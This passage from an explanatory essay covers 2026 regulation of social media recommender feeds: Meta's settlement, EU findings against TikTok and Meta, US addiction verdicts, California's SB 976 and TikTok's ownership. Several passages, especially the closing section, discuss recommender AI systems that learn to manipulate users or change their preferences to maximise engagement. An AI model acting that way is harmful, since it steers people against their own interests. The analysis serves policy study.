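The settlement's terms come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), and the deadline from PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) explains that Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, plus about $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar penalties and restrictions. If they do, the daily limit also drops to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta would lose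 more of its teenage users' time, but these competitors could no longer gain the hours it lost.

Child-safety groups wanted the Meta settlement to set different defaults. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, it leaves important engagement-maximising features in place unless users act. 5Rights' *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* makes the same complaint about the chronological feed and the autoplay switch. Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that nobody gets everything in a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one.

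The groups are probably right that the default matters most. Most people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's algorithmic feed, although they could have switched it off. Few teenagers are likely to look for a less engaging version of Instagram.

The time limits will affect the heaviest users. Meta's data showed that the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). A monthly limit of 90 hours would cut that by more than a third. It would not affect a teenager who scrolls for an hour a day.

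### Audits and access to data

The DSA gives outsiders the most extensive rights to examine how feeds work. The largest platforms must assess each year whether their services, including the design of their recommender systems, create "systemic risks" in areas such as mental health, the protection of minors and elections. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study these risks. Regulators can also require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender.

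The Commission has enforced part of this. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to cover the company's switch to a Grok-based recommender.

Under the American settlement, an independent auditor gets wide access to information and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. New Mexico had asked for something stronger, a "Child Safety Monitor", but the judge refused. He thought the monitor would decide which harms to measure, set acceptable levels and then force Meta to make a different product. He did require Meta to keep its library of public posts open to researchers, with university review boards instead of the company governing access, according to *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

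Public posts can show what people wrote, but not how a recommender responded to one person's clicks.

### The European cases on addictive design

The Commission has applied the duty to reduce systemic risks to features that keep people scrolling. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok, arguing that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos can put them on "autopilot" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called this description of its platform "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, naming endless scroll, autoplay, push notifications and their recommender systems.

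On 6 November the Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission sees a risk of the algorithm exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". Of these cases, this is the closest to a feedback loop, because a rabbit hole forms when a feed responds to what someone watches by showing more of it.

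Companies can answer preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and can challenge a decision in court. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue.

The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, addresses Chollet's fear more directly. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. But the word "purposefully" makes it hard to apply to a feed that nobody designed to manipulate, and a regulator would also have to show that the system appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.

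### The American verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. In 2026, plaintiffs got around it by suing over the apps' design instead of users' posts.

On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The verdict held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, and in June the judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

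In New Mexico, a jury had decided the day before that Meta broke the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times, and set a penalty of $375 million. After a second phase without a jury, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal idea that courts have used against polluters. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Meta planned to appeal and had no deadline for the product changes.

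According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state had alleged that Meta's recommendation systems actively directed child accounts towards harm. But Biedscheid refused to order any change to the algorithms. He found the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and compared them to putting the owner of a polluting factory into receivership. He also thought that changes to ranking would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. The evidence persuaded him that endless scroll and autoplay contribute to problematic use, but he didn't restrict them either, because restricting one company could badly damage it while its rivals kept the same features. He concluded that such features "require legislative or executive branch action" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

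Four days later, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court let thousands of similar suits go ahead, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. It held only that it had no jurisdiction over the companies' appeal yet, because Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued, Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reported. The companies can still raise that defence later. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had already settled the first federal case brought by a school district, and the next should begin in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

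Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s began in December 2025, and France approved a ban for under-15s in July 2026. Age limits like these remove children from the feedback loop but leave it unchanged for everyone else. In the United States, a Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act again in the week of Biedscheid's order.

### A mirror of the user's interests

SB 976 goes further than the settlement because it turns off personalisation for minors unless a parent agrees. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected most of a challenge by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, partly because the outcome might depend on how each company's algorithm worked. Meta (2025), Google and TikTok then sued in their own names.

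On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila declined to block the law while the case continues. The companies had relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to allow or remove as protected expression. The Court had expressly left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Davila distinguished personalised feeds from those decisions, calling such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). He reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that someone will watch them, without holding any view about cats.

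Turning on X's algorithm shifted people's opinions about the news. Davila's comparison to a mirror is wrong as a description of what feeds do to people, because a mirror doesn't change the person in front of it.

His legal conclusion may still hold, since he was deciding whether the feed expresses a message from the company, and a feed, like a slot machine, can form habits without expressing one. California argues both that feeds form habits and that they don't express a message. Its brief to the Ninth Circuit in October calls personalised feeds "habit-forming" and "addictive", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). If feeds only reflected interests that users already had, the state would have less reason to regulate them.

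His line is harder to apply to a real ranking formula, which mixes predictions with the company's own judgements. X adds a bonus for conversation between people who follow each other, and Kuaishou reduced the reward for content farms. Both look more like editorial decisions. The distinction, taken to its conclusion, would give an operator who steered users towards a political opinion (Chollet's worst case) a stronger free-speech claim than one who only wanted clicks (Russell's). In Sparr's simulation, the two kinds of recommender differed only in which clicks earned a point, so a court would have to examine the reward to tell them apart.

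The more a feed counts as the companies' own speech, the weaker their claim under Section 230 that they only carry other people's speech. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, let a suit against TikTok proceed because it considered the app's recommendations TikTok's own speech.

Critics argue that the law violates the rights of teenagers as well as companies. Mackey (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that young people have a right to receive recommended posts and that requiring a parent's permission restricts that right. The group made this argument to the Ninth Circuit in September, with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The objection is serious because the law covers every recommended post, including those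 that help an isolated teenager find people like herself.

### TikTok and foreign control of ranking

In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to give up control of the app or see it banned in the United States. The government feared that China could collect data on Americans and secretly steer them by changing what the app recommended. The law therefore also barred ByteDance from continuing to cooperate with the new owner on the recommendation algorithm.

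The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the danger to Americans' data, and did not decide whether fear of covert changes to a feed would have been enough. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, and a joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and that Oracle would secure the algorithm.

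This changes who could steer the feed, but an American owner can edit the reward as easily as a Chinese one could, and the law doesn't require the owner to disclose the change. Retraining on American data may remove any hidden preferences ByteDance had put there, but a system retrained on the same kinds of reactions will have the same incentives as before.

### What the critics dispute

Scientists disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word for heavy use of social media. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but no equivalent for social media. Meta prefers the term "problematic use". According to an internal presentation from 2022, 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram each week showed signs of it.

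It is also difficult to show that feeds cause mental illness. The New Mexico court relied on Zachary Ward's analysis of a youth survey, which concluded that 21% of 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Researchers often calculate such a share as

*p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

where *p* is the share of people exposed and *RR* is how many times as common the problem is among them as among everyone else. If 90% of teenagers used social media and concerns were 1.3 times as common among them (both invented numbers), the result would be 21%. The formula gives the same answer if unhappy teenagers simply spend more time online. So the figure is only as good as the evidence that social media caused the difference.

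Meta's expert, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis, but Judge Biedscheid found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. The judge also had internal documents, including one linking fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on Instagram. That document is better evidence that Meta knew how to increase use than that the use made anyone ill.

Regulators may not need a medical label for this behaviour, since the phone-limit experiment suggests that many people use their apps more than they want to.

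The alternative feeds have drawbacks too. In Meta's 2020 experiment, the chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Chronological ordering also favours whoever posts most often, and a new user who follows few accounts would see few posts.

### Which measures reach a long horizon

None of these American rules limits how far ahead a system may plan. A teenager limited to two hours a day can still watch 240 thirty-second videos. In the earlier worked example, a post that changed the user increased the total reward once more than 15 other posts followed it, and training can also credit that post for the next day's viewing. If the reward is time spent, the daily limit removes the incentive to make a teenager want more only if she already reaches it every day.

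Turning off autoplay or notifications makes it easier for users to stop, but doesn't change how the system is trained. Survey answers and bridging change the system's objective but not its time horizon, so a system trained to maximize either one over months could still score higher by changing its users.

Turning off personalisation addresses Russell's problem, however far ahead the system optimises, because a feed that doesn't use a person's reactions can't learn to change that person in particular. SB 976 turns it off by default for minors, while the DSA and the settlement leave the choice to the user. A company could still use long A/B tests to find which non-personalised feed makes people come back most.

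European regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works, which could also reveal how long after a recommendation its training counts rewards. A rule could then limit that period, for example to one session. Biedscheid rejected New Mexico's proposals partly because nobody could measure compliance, and a time limit is at least measurable. Such a rule would probably face the same free-speech challenge, and it could bring back the clickbait that longer periods discourage. It would also have to cover the tests that companies use to decide which version to launch. Otherwise, a company like Kuaishou could train on one video at a time and still choose the version with the best seven-day retention.
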